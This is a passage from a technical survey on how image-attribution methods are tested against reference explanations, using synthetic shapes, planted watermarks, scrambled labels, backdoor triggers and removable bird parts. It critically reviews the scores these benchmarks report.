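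Under one of the rules, the letter matters only if the large box is absent. Thirteen of 15 methods, counting variants, did worst on images with the large box and a B. Most of those 13 put more attribution on the letter than on the box, even though the letter doesn't matter in these images.

### Making every part necessary

A dataset can also force a network to use several parts, by giving it no way to succeed with fewer. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, did this in one of four tasks with tetrominoes, figures made of four square blocks. All the tasks use a T and an L on greyscale backgrounds of 64 by 64 pixels:

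- **Linear:** Each image has either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
- **Multiplicative:** The shapes and places are the same, but the shape scales the brightness of the background.
- **Rigid:** A T or an L appears in a random place and orientation.
- **XOR:** Both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether both differ from the background in the same direction.

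In the XOR task, neither shape alone predicts the label, so a network that used only one would be right half the time. The trained networks were right at least 99.9% of the time, so they must have used information from both. In the linear task, a network could detect only the T and output "L" when it is missing. Because a missing T is informative, Clark and colleagues include both places in the reference for every image.

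Noise can also make a network use more of a shape. A few pixels are enough to recognise a T in a clean picture, but if every pixel has independent noise, using more of them improves accuracy. If the whole shape allows 90% accuracy and all its pixels are equally informative, a network that averages only a quarter of them can reach at most 74%. Accuracy close to the best possible is therefore evidence that the network uses most of the shape when images are noisy, but not when they are clean, like SMERF's, because a few pixels are then enough.

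The reference in XAI-TRIS describes the data, not the classifier. Clark and colleagues consider a pixel important if it is associated with the label, either statistically or by construction. They use white noise, smoothed noise and ImageNet photographs as backgrounds. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so pixels next to a shape can act as suppressors. Any attribution to these pixels counts as an error, even if the classifier's output depends on them.

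The accuracies suggest that this happened. On the linear task, a linear classifier was 89.7% accurate with white noise and 100% accurate with smoothed noise, even though the shape was fainter in the smoothed images.

Clark and colleagues also describe their XOR reference as equivalent to one based on statistical association. This can't be true of single pixels, because the class depends only on how the two shapes combine.

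No method did best on all the tasks, and most did worse with smoothed noise than with white noise. When the shapes had random positions on smoothed noise, nearly every method did worse than a Laplace filter, which finds edges in the picture without using the network. This result matters to anyone who uses these maps to locate the features that define a class. It is weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent the networks, because the networks may well have depended on the noise around the shapes. The shapes also stood out strongly in this task, which helps an edge filter.

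### When the mask doesn't fit the learned rule

Even with all these precautions, a network may not use every pixel of an object. Suppose an image of 64 by 64 pixels contains a square of 20 by 20, and a network recognises the square by its four corners, each 3 by 3 pixels. A faithful map marks 36 of the square's 400 pixels. The table compares this map with a uniform map of the whole image, using the full square as the reference. Cosine similarity, the score that Domeniconi and colleagues use, measures how close two sets of numbers are to being proportional.

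| Score against the full square | Faithful map of the corners | Uniform map |
|---|---|---|
| Share inside | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Soft F1 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| IoU | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.30 | 0.31 |

On three of the four scores, the faithful map does slightly worse than a map with no information. Clark and colleagues recognise that a network may use only some of the designed pixels, which is why they include the share inside among their scores. But a map that marked only the middle of the square, which this network ignores, would also get 1.00 on this score.

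The mask can also be too small. A network that detects outlines compares pixels on both sides of the edge. The square's outermost ring has 76 pixels, and the ring just outside the square has 84. If a faithful map spreads its attribution evenly over both rings, only 48% falls inside the mask, so the map fails SMERF's criterion that more than half must fall inside.

The fit of the mask matters even more when researchers use it to judge other tests. Domeniconi and colleagues used their shapes to choose among scores that need no reference. They recommend ARCC, a new score that combines a deletion test called ROAD, how little of the image a map marks, and how similar the map remains when the method explains the masked image. On their dataset, ARCC had the highest correlation with cosine similarity to the mask. If the networks used only parts of the shapes, this ranking could favour scores that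 reward maps for covering whole shapes.

They also compared the scores on FunnyBirds, whose makers measured part of the reference by intervention. ARCC did about as well as ROAD alone on that dataset, so the only evidence that ARCC improves on ROAD comes from the dataset with assumed masks. Average Drop, a popular score that a map can maximise by marking the entire image, had the lowest correlation on both datasets. That finding is more secure because it doesn't depend on whether the networks used the whole shape.

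## Forcing a trained classifier to depend on a known region

When several cues predict the label, high accuracy doesn't show whether a network used the one researchers planted. Zhou and colleagues make the labels hard to predict from the original photographs, so that only the planted cue can explain high accuracy.

### Scrambling the labels

The procedure starts with photographs of two classes, such as two species of bird:

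1. Keep each photograph's label with probability r, and otherwise switch it to the other class.
2. Change part of the photograph in a way that depends on the new label, for example by adding a watermark to every photograph now labelled "positive".
3. Train a network on the result and measure its accuracy on new photographs treated the same way.

Suppose r = 0.8. A network that recognises the species perfectly but ignores the watermark does best by outputting the species, which matches the new label 80% of the time. If r = 0.2, it does best by outputting the wrong species, which also matches the new label 80% of the time. The expected accuracy of any network that ignores the watermark is therefore at most max(r, 1 − r). When r = 0.5, the species gives no information about the new label, and the bound is 50%.

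For more than two classes, the researchers set a probability for each change from an old label to a new one. The bound is the largest of these probabilities. If there are ten classes and every new label is equally likely, a network that ignores the mark is right 10% of the time.

### What 200 test photographs can prove

The bound applies to expected accuracy, so a network that ignores the watermark could still exceed it by luck. If the bound is b, the probability that such a network labels at least n of N test photographs correctly is at most

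Σₖ₌ₙᴺ C(N, k) bᵏ (1 − b)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k photographs from N. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test photographs for each pair of species, for which the formula gives these values:

| r | Correct out of 200 | Probability without using the mark, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 190 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.8 | 190 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.9 | 190 | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | 170 | 4.3% |

The first result leaves no practical doubt. The last is weak evidence, especially if researchers train many networks and keep those that pass. If 20 networks ignored the mark and each had an expected accuracy of 80% on its own set of test photographs, the chance that at least one would classify at least 170 correctly is more than half.

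Even when a network's accuracy is certain to be above the bound, the network may rely on the watermark only occasionally. With r = 0.8, it could reach 85% by using the watermark in a quarter of the photographs and the bird in the rest, since 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85. With r = 0.5, such a network needs the watermark in 90% of the photographs to reach 95%. Random labels therefore give much stronger evidence about individual images.

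### Where a mark could have been

A network can also use the absence of a mark. Suppose positive photographs have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network could use only the top and output "negative" when there is no watermark there. For a negative photograph, a faithful map would highlight the empty strip at the top, not the watermark at the bottom.

Zhou and colleagues therefore use the joint effective region, which contains every pixel that the change made for any class could have affected. In this example it includes both strips. If a watermark can appear anywhere inside a rectangle, the region includes the whole rectangle, even in photographs without a watermark. This avoids rejecting correct maps, but if a mark could appear anywhere in the image, every map would get a perfect score.

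*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows why the absence of a cue matters, with an experiment that added a red square to the bottom-right corner of training photographs of sheep, but not of cows, and left the test photographs unaltered. The network learned to identify sheep by the square. According to the paper, methods that analyse only the test image can't reveal this because the square isn't there. That seems too strong for a square with a fixed position. If the network calls a sheep a cow because the corner has no square, the corner is part of the correct explanation, and a method could in principle mark it. But a user who saw the marked corner would still not know what was missing.

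### Objections to earlier planted cues

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, placed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. Their network correctly classified 97% of the backgrounds without an animal. They took this as evidence that the network had learned the background, and used a mask covering only the background as a reference.

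Zhou and colleagues trained a network on this dataset and found that it was highly accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both. The animal and background are redundant, as in the "A or B" rule, so a map that marks the animal may be correct. They also point out that cutting a dog out of a background leaves a dog-shaped hole, so a map that marks everything around the dog could mean that the network uses the dog's outline.

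Adebayo and colleagues also used a reference that weighted the background mask by the attribution map for the same background without the animal. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of an image, had a similarity of 0.075 to the plain mask but 0.98 to the weighted one. The second score is weak evidence of faithfulness because the weighted mask is partly VarGrad's own output.

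Zhou and colleagues raise similar objections to BAM, in which Yang and Kim pasted objects into scenes. When a dog appears only in certain scenes, a network could ignore the dog and recognise the scene. Removing the object or the scene could also produce off-distribution images. Both BAM and the 2020 experiment also leave out places where the absence of a cue might matter. The first objection is right about the design but is weaker against the networks Yang and Kim trained, because removing the dog made several of them clearly less accurate.

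### Five artefacts in bird photographs

For their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues chose pairs of similar species, such as two kinds of tern, and collected 1,000 training photographs of each species. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks from scratch with r = 0.5, each on a random pair and one of five changes:

- blur around the edge of the photograph;
- a darker centre;
- a vertical stripe with shifted colours;
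- a vertical stripe with random pixels;
- a watermark reading "IMG" and four random digits.

The researchers altered only the positive photographs. Seventy of the 100 networks had a test accuracy above 95%, and the researchers used these to test the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP. They expected nearly all the attribution to fall inside the joint effective region.

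No method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a uniform map. The results also depended on the type of change, and methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks detected watermarks and predicted "negative" by default. LIME can only hide a watermark that is present, not add a missing one.

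They also followed the networks during training. As accuracy rises above 50%, a network must rely more on the planted change, so the change's share of the attribution should rise. The trend was clear for SHAP with watermarks, but weak or noisy for the other combinations of method and change. In another 100 runs, they varied how visible the change was, for instance by using font sizes from 7 to 15 pixels for the watermark. Again, only SHAP with watermarks improved consistently as visibility increased. The other combinations' inconsistency is a serious weakness for anyone using these methods to search for artefacts they can't already see.

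Another 120 runs varied r from 0.5 to 1, making the birds increasingly useful. Zhou and colleagues calculate from Shapley values that, for a perfectly accurate network, the planted change should get at least 1.5 − r of the credit, which is all of it at r = 0.5, 70% at r = 0.8 and half at r = 1. The share SHAP gave to the planted change declined as expected for watermarks but not for the other changes.

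This last standard is questionable as a test of faithfulness. At r = 1 the labels are the original ones, and a network could recognise every bird and ignore the watermark. The calculation would still give the watermark half the credit, because it measures how well the watermark predicts the network's answer, and in this dataset the two always agree. A method that correctly gave the watermark no credit would fail the test. Zhou and colleagues note that the definition has a counter-intuitive consequence, but leave open whether it is reasonable.

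### What high accuracy doesn't guarantee

High accuracy with random labels shows that the network gets information from the region, but not which pixels it uses there. It might use only some of them, as with the square recognised by its corners.

It also does not show that pixels outside the region are irrelevant. These pixels can contribute to the high performance, although Zhou and colleagues write that they cannot. Suppose positive images have a darker centre. Because some photographs are darker than others, a sensible network might subtract the centre's average brightness from the edge's and answer "positive" if the difference is large enough. The edge is then a suppressor, like the wall behind the factory parts, and darkening the edge alone could change the answer.

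A correct gradient map of the difference would put exactly half its attribution on the centre, whatever the centre's size, because the weights in each part add up to the same total. The map would therefore fail if judged against the expected score of nearly 100%.

Nobody has shown that the networks in the experiment made such comparisons, but Zhou and colleagues could check by changing the brightness of the edge alone. This problem is less likely to affect the watermark results because the rectangle usually includes the pixels around the text. The low scores are therefore good evidence that the maps don't reliably reveal planted artefacts, but they don't measure how unfaithful the maps are.

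### Networks that don't use the mark

An explanation method that always highlights watermarks would do well on a network that depends on them. To detect this, researchers need to test the method on a second network that ignores watermarks.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained such pairs on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They marked one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To measure reliance, they added the mark to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the marked class. They treated the network as relying on the mark if more than 85% switched, and as not relying on it if fewer than 10% switched for every mark and class.

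The table shows how similar the maps of tagged images were to a mask of the tag, where 1 means identical. The first number in each cell is for the network that relied on the tag and the second is for the one that didn't.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
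| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the maps barely distinguished the two networks, and the gradient map resembled the tag more when the network didn't rely on it. Without the second position for comparison, the high scores in the first would have looked like successes. However, a tag may shift a network's scores without changing many classifications, so its true importance in the second network may not be zero.

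*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations of networks with and without a planted shortcut, but concludes that some methods may work even when the user doesn't know what the shortcut is.

The cat and dog experiment by Clark and colleagues included a third group of networks, trained on images without watermarks. When the researchers added watermarks to the test images, all five attribution methods gave the watermarked area more importance in these networks than in those that had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. A user who ranked the networks by these maps would suspect the wrong ones of using the shortcut. The maps may still be partly faithful, because an unfamiliar watermark can disturb a network. The third group's AUC fell from 0.90 on unmarked images to 0.87 when half the images had watermarks.

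Clark and colleagues also trained networks on the same pictures with the numbers reversed, so that 0 meant bright and 1 meant dark. Accuracy was much the same, but SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same for networks trained with watermarks. Clark and colleagues conclude that these methods respond strongly to the size of the input values. The baseline could explain the result for integrated gradients. If it was all zeros, as is common, reversing the numbers changed it from black to white, and a pale watermark is much closer to white.

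Varying the strength of the shortcut is another way to test whether maps reflect how much a network relies on it. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes networks trained to distinguish zebras from horses, with a watermark on a growing share of the zebras. Between a share of 25% and the highest share, the watermark's average rank among 12 image segments rose only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the difference in accuracy between marked and unmarked test sets grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. At the highest share, the network used only the watermark. The paper presents the early high rank as an advantage, since it reveals a shortcut that hardly affects accuracy. But this also makes the rank a poor measure of the shortcut's strength, and without a network that ignores the watermark for comparison, the rank could partly reflect how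 much the watermark stands out.

Marks that don't stand out are harder to find. All four methods in the 2022 experiments by Adebayo and colleagues had difficulty with the blurred background. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) changed the brightness of chest X-rays in one class. Searching for unusual groups of images revealed the affected X-rays, but searching for unusual neurons did not.

### Backdoors with a known removal value

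A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a network by adding a pattern, called the trigger, to some training images and changing their labels to a target class. The network then behaves normally unless an image contains the trigger. A backdoored network is a convenient reference because researchers have the same image with and without the trigger, so the original pixels are a natural replacement when removing it.

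Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted triggers in 36 networks and tested seven attribution methods. They drew a box around the area each method highlighted, restored the original pixels inside it and checked whether the correct class returned. With a 20 by 20 pixel trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM's boxes on a ResNet-50 restored the class every time, although their average IoU with the trigger was only 0.16. A box far larger than the trigger can restore the class by covering enough of it, so passing this test does not show that a method located the trigger precisely.

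Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, restore a fixed number of the highest-ranked pixels instead. One of their scores measures how much of the trigger's effect on the target logit f remains:

remaining effect = [f(restored) − f(clean)] / [f(triggered) − f(clean)]

If the target logit is 2 for the clean image, 10 with the trigger and 4 after restoration, a quarter of the effect remains. The trigger causes the entire rise from 2 to 10 because nothing else in the image changed. But most attribution methods don't explain this rise. If integrated gradients starts from a black image with a logit of 0, its attributions must sum to 10, and some of that total may correctly belong to the rest of the image. A score based only on how much of the trigger a map covers would penalise the map for including those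 other pixels.

Yang and colleagues compared nine methods on traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. SmoothGrad and a variant of integrated gradients were best at locating the trigger. Gradient methods did better when the researchers ignored whether attributions were positive or negative, and Grad-CAM did better when it explained probabilities instead of logits. The final comparison used the settings that suited each family, so it shows how well the methods can perform when well configured. More visible triggers weren't easier to locate, which agrees with most of Zhou and colleagues' results on visibility.

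In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 backdoors in an ImageNet network and tested 16 attribution methods on images where the trigger was a patch. Most methods struggled to match the patch better than an edge detector that didn't use the network, even though the researchers had blurred the patches' edges. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which built on this benchmark, describes tests with backdoors as a basic sanity check, since not all faults in real networks resemble backdoors.

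The reference explanation sometimes also has to include more than the trigger. One of Casper and colleagues' backdoors makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan if the picture contains a green star. During training, they also added the star to pictures of other things without changing the labels, so that the star alone would not change the classification. The designed rule is therefore "wallet and star", and scoring a faithful map against a mask of the star alone would penalise it for marking the wallet.

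## Measuring causes by removing parts of an image

Planted marks and triggers make a network depend on something researchers chose. The alternative is to train a network without planting anything, then measure what each part of an image contributes to its output. This takes two pictures of the same scene, one complete and one without part S:

importance of S = f(x) − f(x without S)

Here f is usually the logit of the correct class. If the logit is 12 for a complete bird and 9 for the same bird without its beak, the beak has an importance of 3. If the scene is computer-generated, the software can render it again without the beak.

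### Birds with removable parts

For *FunnyBirds* (2023), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth modelled 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings, which fit onto the same neutral body. They drew 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations at random to serve as species. Each species has 1,000 training images and 10 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds.

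A network that had seen only complete birds might respond erratically to one without a beak. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed between zero and five random parts from each bird in half of the training images. An incomplete bird can fit several species, so during training they counted every species that has all the remaining parts as equally correct. When they removed all the parts, classification was no better than guessing, which shows that the backgrounds don't reveal the species.

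The benchmark has six tests:

| Test | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|
| Controlled synthetic data check | Marks every part in some set that is enough to identify the species |
| Preservation check | Marks parts that keep the predicted species when the other parts are gone |
| Deletion check | Marks parts whose joint removal changes the predicted species |
| Distractibility | Leaves out parts and background objects whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5% |
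| Single deletion | Ranks the parts by the effect of removing each one |
| Target sensitivity | Highlights the parts that the bird shares with whichever species the user asks about |

The controlled synthetic data check relies on the designed rule, so it excludes misclassified birds. The other tests use the network's own responses. The first four tests also need a threshold for how much attribution a part must receive to count as marked. Hesse and colleagues choose the threshold that best balances missed parts against superfluous ones, which favours the explanation methods being tested.

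Single deletion comes closest to testing faithfulness as a matter of degree. It adds up the attribution within each part, ranks the parts by these totals, and compares the ranking with the measured importance using Spearman's correlation, ρ. The score is ½ + ρ/2, averaged over the test birds, so 0.5 means no correlation. Suppose removing the wings, tail, beak, feet and eyes lowers the logit by 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0.5, and a map ranks them as wings, beak, tail, eyes, feet. Two neighbouring pairs are swapped, so ρ is 0.8 and the score is 0.9.

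### Finding the parts and ranking them

The table converts the published single deletion scores back into correlations.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

All three networks were at least 98% accurate, but no method ranked the parts well on all of them. Integrated gradients did much better at identifying which parts matter, with combined scores of 0.86 to 0.95 on the first four tests. Hesse and colleagues suggest that either existing methods can't reliably convey relative importance, or a map is too simple to describe the network.

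The differences between methods on ResNet-50 are too small to support a ranking. Retraining a network with a different random seed changed the single deletion score by up to 0.03, or 0.06 in correlation, in the cases the researchers checked. The drop in RISE's correlation from 0.58 on the vision transformer to 0.12 on ResNet-50 is far larger. The published results also lack a score for a uniform map, which would rank the parts by size. If networks depend more on large parts, such a map could have a positive correlation without containing any information about the network.

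BagNet, a network that evaluates small patches separately and adds up the results, had the best overall score, 0.90. LIME's overall score of about 0.30 is artificially low because Hesse and colleagues treat its output as a yes-or-no mask, which can't rank parts, and enter zeros for the two tests that need a ranking. On the single deletion scale, a zero would normally mean a perfectly reversed ranking. LIME did about as well as integrated gradients on the first four tests.

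Another low score came from a programming error. ProtoPNet, a network that explains its decisions by comparing patches of an image with patches from training images, scored 0.24 on single deletion. Hesse and colleagues attributed its poor results to similarities that make little sense to people and to poor localisation. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, found a mistake in the published code. Correcting it raised the score to 0.75, among the best in the benchmark. When they also replaced ProtoPNet's rectangular boxes with its more detailed similarity maps, the score rose to 0.83, but scores fell on three of the tests for finding the right parts. The results therefore depend partly on how researchers translate an explanation into scores for parts.

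Single deletion remains in use. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), from November, uses it to test a new attribution method.

### From rendered birds to photographs

Photographs have no ready-made parts to remove, so Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, divided ImageNet photographs into 16 equal patches. They measured how far the correct logit fell when they replaced each patch with a uniform one. They also trained existing networks further, with one random patch missing from half of the photographs, so that the test images would resemble the training data. Choosing the patches at random keeps the hole from revealing an object's class, which it could do if it followed the object's outline. Because the patches are equal, an attribution map with the same value everywhere can't benefit from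 differences in patch size.

The extra training changed accuracy on complete photographs by at most 1.3 percentage points. But when the researchers deleted the patch whose removal lowered accuracy most, ResNet-50 was right 54% of the time after the extra training and 42% before. The reference therefore applies to the retrained network, and the original network may have depended on the patches differently.

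### Birds as silhouettes

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adapted FunnyBirds to black-and-white images by turning each bird into a white silhouette. Some species had differed only in colour and became identical, so the researchers kept 47 of the 50. They used a ResNet50 pre-trained on photographs and trained only its new final layers. It classified the images with an F1 of 0.89. The researchers removed a part by setting its pixels to black.

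The training silhouettes seem to have included incomplete birds, though the researchers don't say so outright. The dataset has 47,470 images, exactly what 47 species would contribute at 1,000 training images and 10 test images each. If the researchers converted the original pictures into silhouettes, about half of the training silhouettes came from the group with randomly missing parts.

Even then, some of the altered test images would be unfamiliar. When FunnyBirds removes a wing, it renders the body behind it, but blackening the wing's pixels leaves a wing-shaped hole in the body. An eye in front of the head is invisible in a complete silhouette, so blackening its pixels cuts a hole that reveals its shape. Rendering the bird without eyes and then converting it to a silhouette would avoid both problems.

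The table shows how well six methods agreed with the reference, with standard deviations across images after the ± sign.

| Method | Similarity | AUC-Borji |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 ± 0.429 | 0.555 ± 0.123 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 ± 0.430 | 0.510 ± 0.098 |
| Gradient | 0.378 ± 0.427 | 0.500 ± 0.026 |
| RISE | 0.343 ± 0.382 | 0.573 ± 0.273 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 (deviation misprinted) | 0.848 ± 0.165 |
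| LIME | 0.293 ± 0.164 | 0.932 ± 0.083 |

The two scores rank the methods in nearly opposite orders, and the gradient-based methods are close to chance on AUC-Borji. The printed deviation for KernelSHAP's similarity is 1.210, which is impossible for a score between 0 and 1. The same value is printed as the deviation for its KL divergence.

LIME's score of 0.932 is weak evidence that it explains the network well. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that LIME and KernelSHAP used a segmentation algorithm that separates the bird from the background. A copy of the bird's silhouette would also separate them, without running the network, and would score 0.95 if the bird filled a tenth of the image and all of its parts counted as relevant.

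They attribute the near-chance scores of the gradient-based methods to maps that concentrate on the centre of the image. This is doubtful for integrated gradients if its baseline of 0 meant black, because the method then couldn't mark the background at all. Negative values inside the bird would explain the score better. If about half of the bird's pixels were negative, they would rank below the background, and the AUC would be close to 0.5.

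The large standard deviations in similarity are another reason to doubt the results. Scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.38 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.49, so deviations of 0.43 mean that many maps scored close to 0 and many others close to 1. A map with a similarity close to 1 nearly matches the reference and should normally have a high AUC-Borji as well, but the gradient's AUC-Borji was close to 0.5 on almost every image. Something other than the quality of the maps, such as the way they were scaled, may therefore have determined many of the similarity scores. Until someone explains this, the experiment is a poor basis for choosing between methods.

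Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that the measured importance is valid however accurate the network is, so an F1 of 0.89 is not itself a problem. This is an advantage over references based on a designed rule. If a network confuses two species because it ignores their feet, removing the feet has no effect, and the reference correctly gives the feet no importance. The researchers could use the same procedure for a time-series classifier with an F1 of only 0.63.

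### Parts that work together

Removing one part at a time gives misleading results when parts interact. As with the two squares, it misses both parts when either one is enough for the output, and it counts the effect twice when both are needed.

Redundancy is common in FunnyBirds by design. For any species, 21 of the possible part combinations differ from it in exactly one part. With 50 species drawn at random, the chance that none of these 21 is another species is about 67%. So for roughly two species in three, any four parts identify the bird, and a network that followed the designed rule perfectly would remain certain of the species after any single part was removed.

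The reference can still rank the parts because it uses the logit. Suppose removing the tail lowers the correct logit from 15 to 12 while the other 49 logits stay at 0. The tail gets an importance of 3, although the probability of the correct species only falls from 0.99999 to 0.9997. The ranking therefore shows which parts raise the correct logit most, but not which parts are necessary for a correct classification.

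Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that single deletion assumes a simplified model in which each part acts separately. They argue that explanations have to simplify and that most existing methods also give each feature its own importance. Their study of photographs has the same limitation. The preservation and deletion checks remove several parts at once, but only the combination that the explanation selects.

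This is a reasonable defence for comparing existing maps, but a fuller reference would take little computation. Five parts can be kept or removed in only 32 combinations, so the 500 test birds would need 16,000 images. Researchers could use the network's outputs for these images to calculate exact Shapley values and list every minimal sufficient set of parts. They could then check whether a method fails only on birds whose parts interact.

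### One score for a whole part

Removing a part also can't show which pixels within it matter. If a network recognises a beak by its tip, removing the beak measures the effect of the whole beak. FunnyBirds adds up the attribution within each part, so it doesn't penalise a map that marks only the tip.

The silhouette benchmark instead compares maps pixel by pixel and gives every pixel in a part the full importance of that part, which creates a bias towards large parts. Suppose the wings have 1,000 pixels, the eyes have 50, and removing either lowers the logit by 2. Every pixel gets a value of 2, so after scaling the total to 1, the wings have 95% of the importance and the eyes 5%. A map that matched the measured effects would give the wings and the eyes 50% each, spread evenly over each part's pixels. Its similarity to the reference would be only 0.55, even though it ranks the two parts correctly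 by the FunnyBirds criterion. Dividing each part's importance by its number of pixels would remove this bias.

### The objection that the test is circular

Measuring importance by removing parts is itself an occlusion method, except that it hides parts instead of square patches, so the benchmark could favour explanation methods that also hide regions.

Lei You's *DECAF* (August 2026) provides evidence of this. For ImageNet photographs divided into 16 patches, the target was measured by deleting single patches. KernelSHAP, which used the same kind of deletion, had the highest correlation with that target, 0.447. For FunnyBirds, the targets were measured by filling in the removed part from its surroundings or with background texture, and KernelSHAP's correlation was 0.299, about the same as RISE's. The two tests used different images as well as different removal methods, so this comparison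 alone is not conclusive.

A comparison within FunnyBirds is clearer. Ranking parts by the size of their removal effect gave an average correlation of 0.913 with the benchmark's own target, but only 0.324 with targets based on other ways of removing parts. A method that repeats the benchmark's measurement can therefore score very well on it but much worse when parts are removed differently. The low correlation doesn't show that re-rendering the bird gives the wrong answer, because FunnyBirds networks are trained on re-rendered birds with missing parts, and birds with patched-over parts may differ from their training images.

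Hiding regions doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. RISE, which hides regions, ranked bird parts for ResNet-50 no better than integrated gradients did. LIME and KernelSHAP used the same removal value as the silhouette reference and still came last on similarity.

Whether the advantage is unfair depends on what the benchmark is for. If a user wants to know how the output would change if a part were missing, the method that predicts this best should win. Nobody can re-render the scene in an ordinary photograph, so it is useful to know which methods can predict the result without re-rendering. But the winner is not necessarily the most faithful method for every question. Using several kinds of removal, each represented in the training images, would show how much a method's score depends on the kind of removal.

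### Features generated from the network

FunnyBirds requires specially trained networks. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, left an ImageNet network unchanged and searched for images that produce a known response. They start with random noise and adjust the pixels in a small patch until the patch activates a chosen class, such as "zebra". They then optimise a second patch to activate another class without affecting the zebra output, whether or not the zebra patch is present. The second patch is then a null feature for "zebra", so a correct map of the zebra output should leave it blank.

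They generated 1,000 such images and compared the attribution on the null feature with the total attribution. Lower scores are better:

| Method | Null feature score |
|---|---|
| Extremal perturbations (search for the smallest region that keeps the prediction) | 0.047 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 |
| Gradient | 0.835 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 |

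Khakzar and colleagues overstate their case when they say that their procedure guarantees that the null feature contributes nothing. In the null feature test, removing patches that should have had no effect still changed the output by about 7% on average. The optimisation also constrains only the patch as a whole, so a faithful map could mark pixels whose effects cancel out, as with Yang and Kim's dog-like patch.

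In another test, Khakzar and colleagues generated two patches that were each enough to produce the same output, so that an existing network followed an "A or B" rule. They expected a good method to give both patches similar attribution, so they measured the correlation between the two amounts. The extremal perturbations method scored −0.68 because it usually marked only one patch, which is correct if the goal is to find a minimal sufficient set. Guided backpropagation had the highest correlation, 0.70, but the researchers caution that such methods may mark both patches simply because they mark everything.

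Optimised patches on random noise are far off-distribution, which is an obvious objection to testing with them. Khakzar and colleagues reply that an attribution method should identify what contributes to the output for any input. They are right about faithfulness, because the network computes an output for noise just as it does for a photograph, and an explanation of either output can be wrong. But a method might fail on these images because the network responds erratically in ways it rarely does to photographs, or succeed because the patches are large, separate and surrounded by noise.

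## What a pass or a failure shows about other classifiers

People who choose an attribution method usually want to use it on their own classifier, which has no reference explanation. A benchmark helps them only if its result carries over from the tested classifier to theirs, and passes carry over differently from failures.

### One failure and one pass

Zhang and colleagues give the general claim a precise form. Let F be a class of models, D a dataset, A an attribution method, and M a score for how well the method's maps match what a model depends on. The method is model-agnostically faithful for the class F, at the threshold γ, if

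M(A(f, D), f, D) ≥ γ for every model f in F

A single model with a score below γ refutes the claim. A score above γ on one model proves nothing about the others, and no number of such scores could prove the claim for a class as large as all convolutional networks.

A verdict also depends on γ and on the method's settings. On the colour counter, LIME failed at γ = 0.5 when the Felzenszwalb algorithm divided up the image. With Quickshift it passed at 0.5 but failed at 0.6, and with the Segment Anything Model it passed at both thresholds. Whether integrated gradients passed also depended on the baseline. A failure therefore counts against a method with particular settings, and its defenders can reply that other settings would have worked. That helps users only if they can find the right settings without a reference. Unlike the colour counter, a photograph has no true background colour to use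 as a baseline.

Passes can still support a weaker claim, that a method works on most networks of a given kind. If a method failed on at least 5% of the networks that a training procedure produces, it would have a less than 5% chance of passing on all of 59 networks drawn at random. But each of the 59 needs a reference, and the networks have to be the kind the user cares about. A single hand-built network can't support this claim, because it is only one case and wasn't drawn at random.

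### From the laboratory to trained networks

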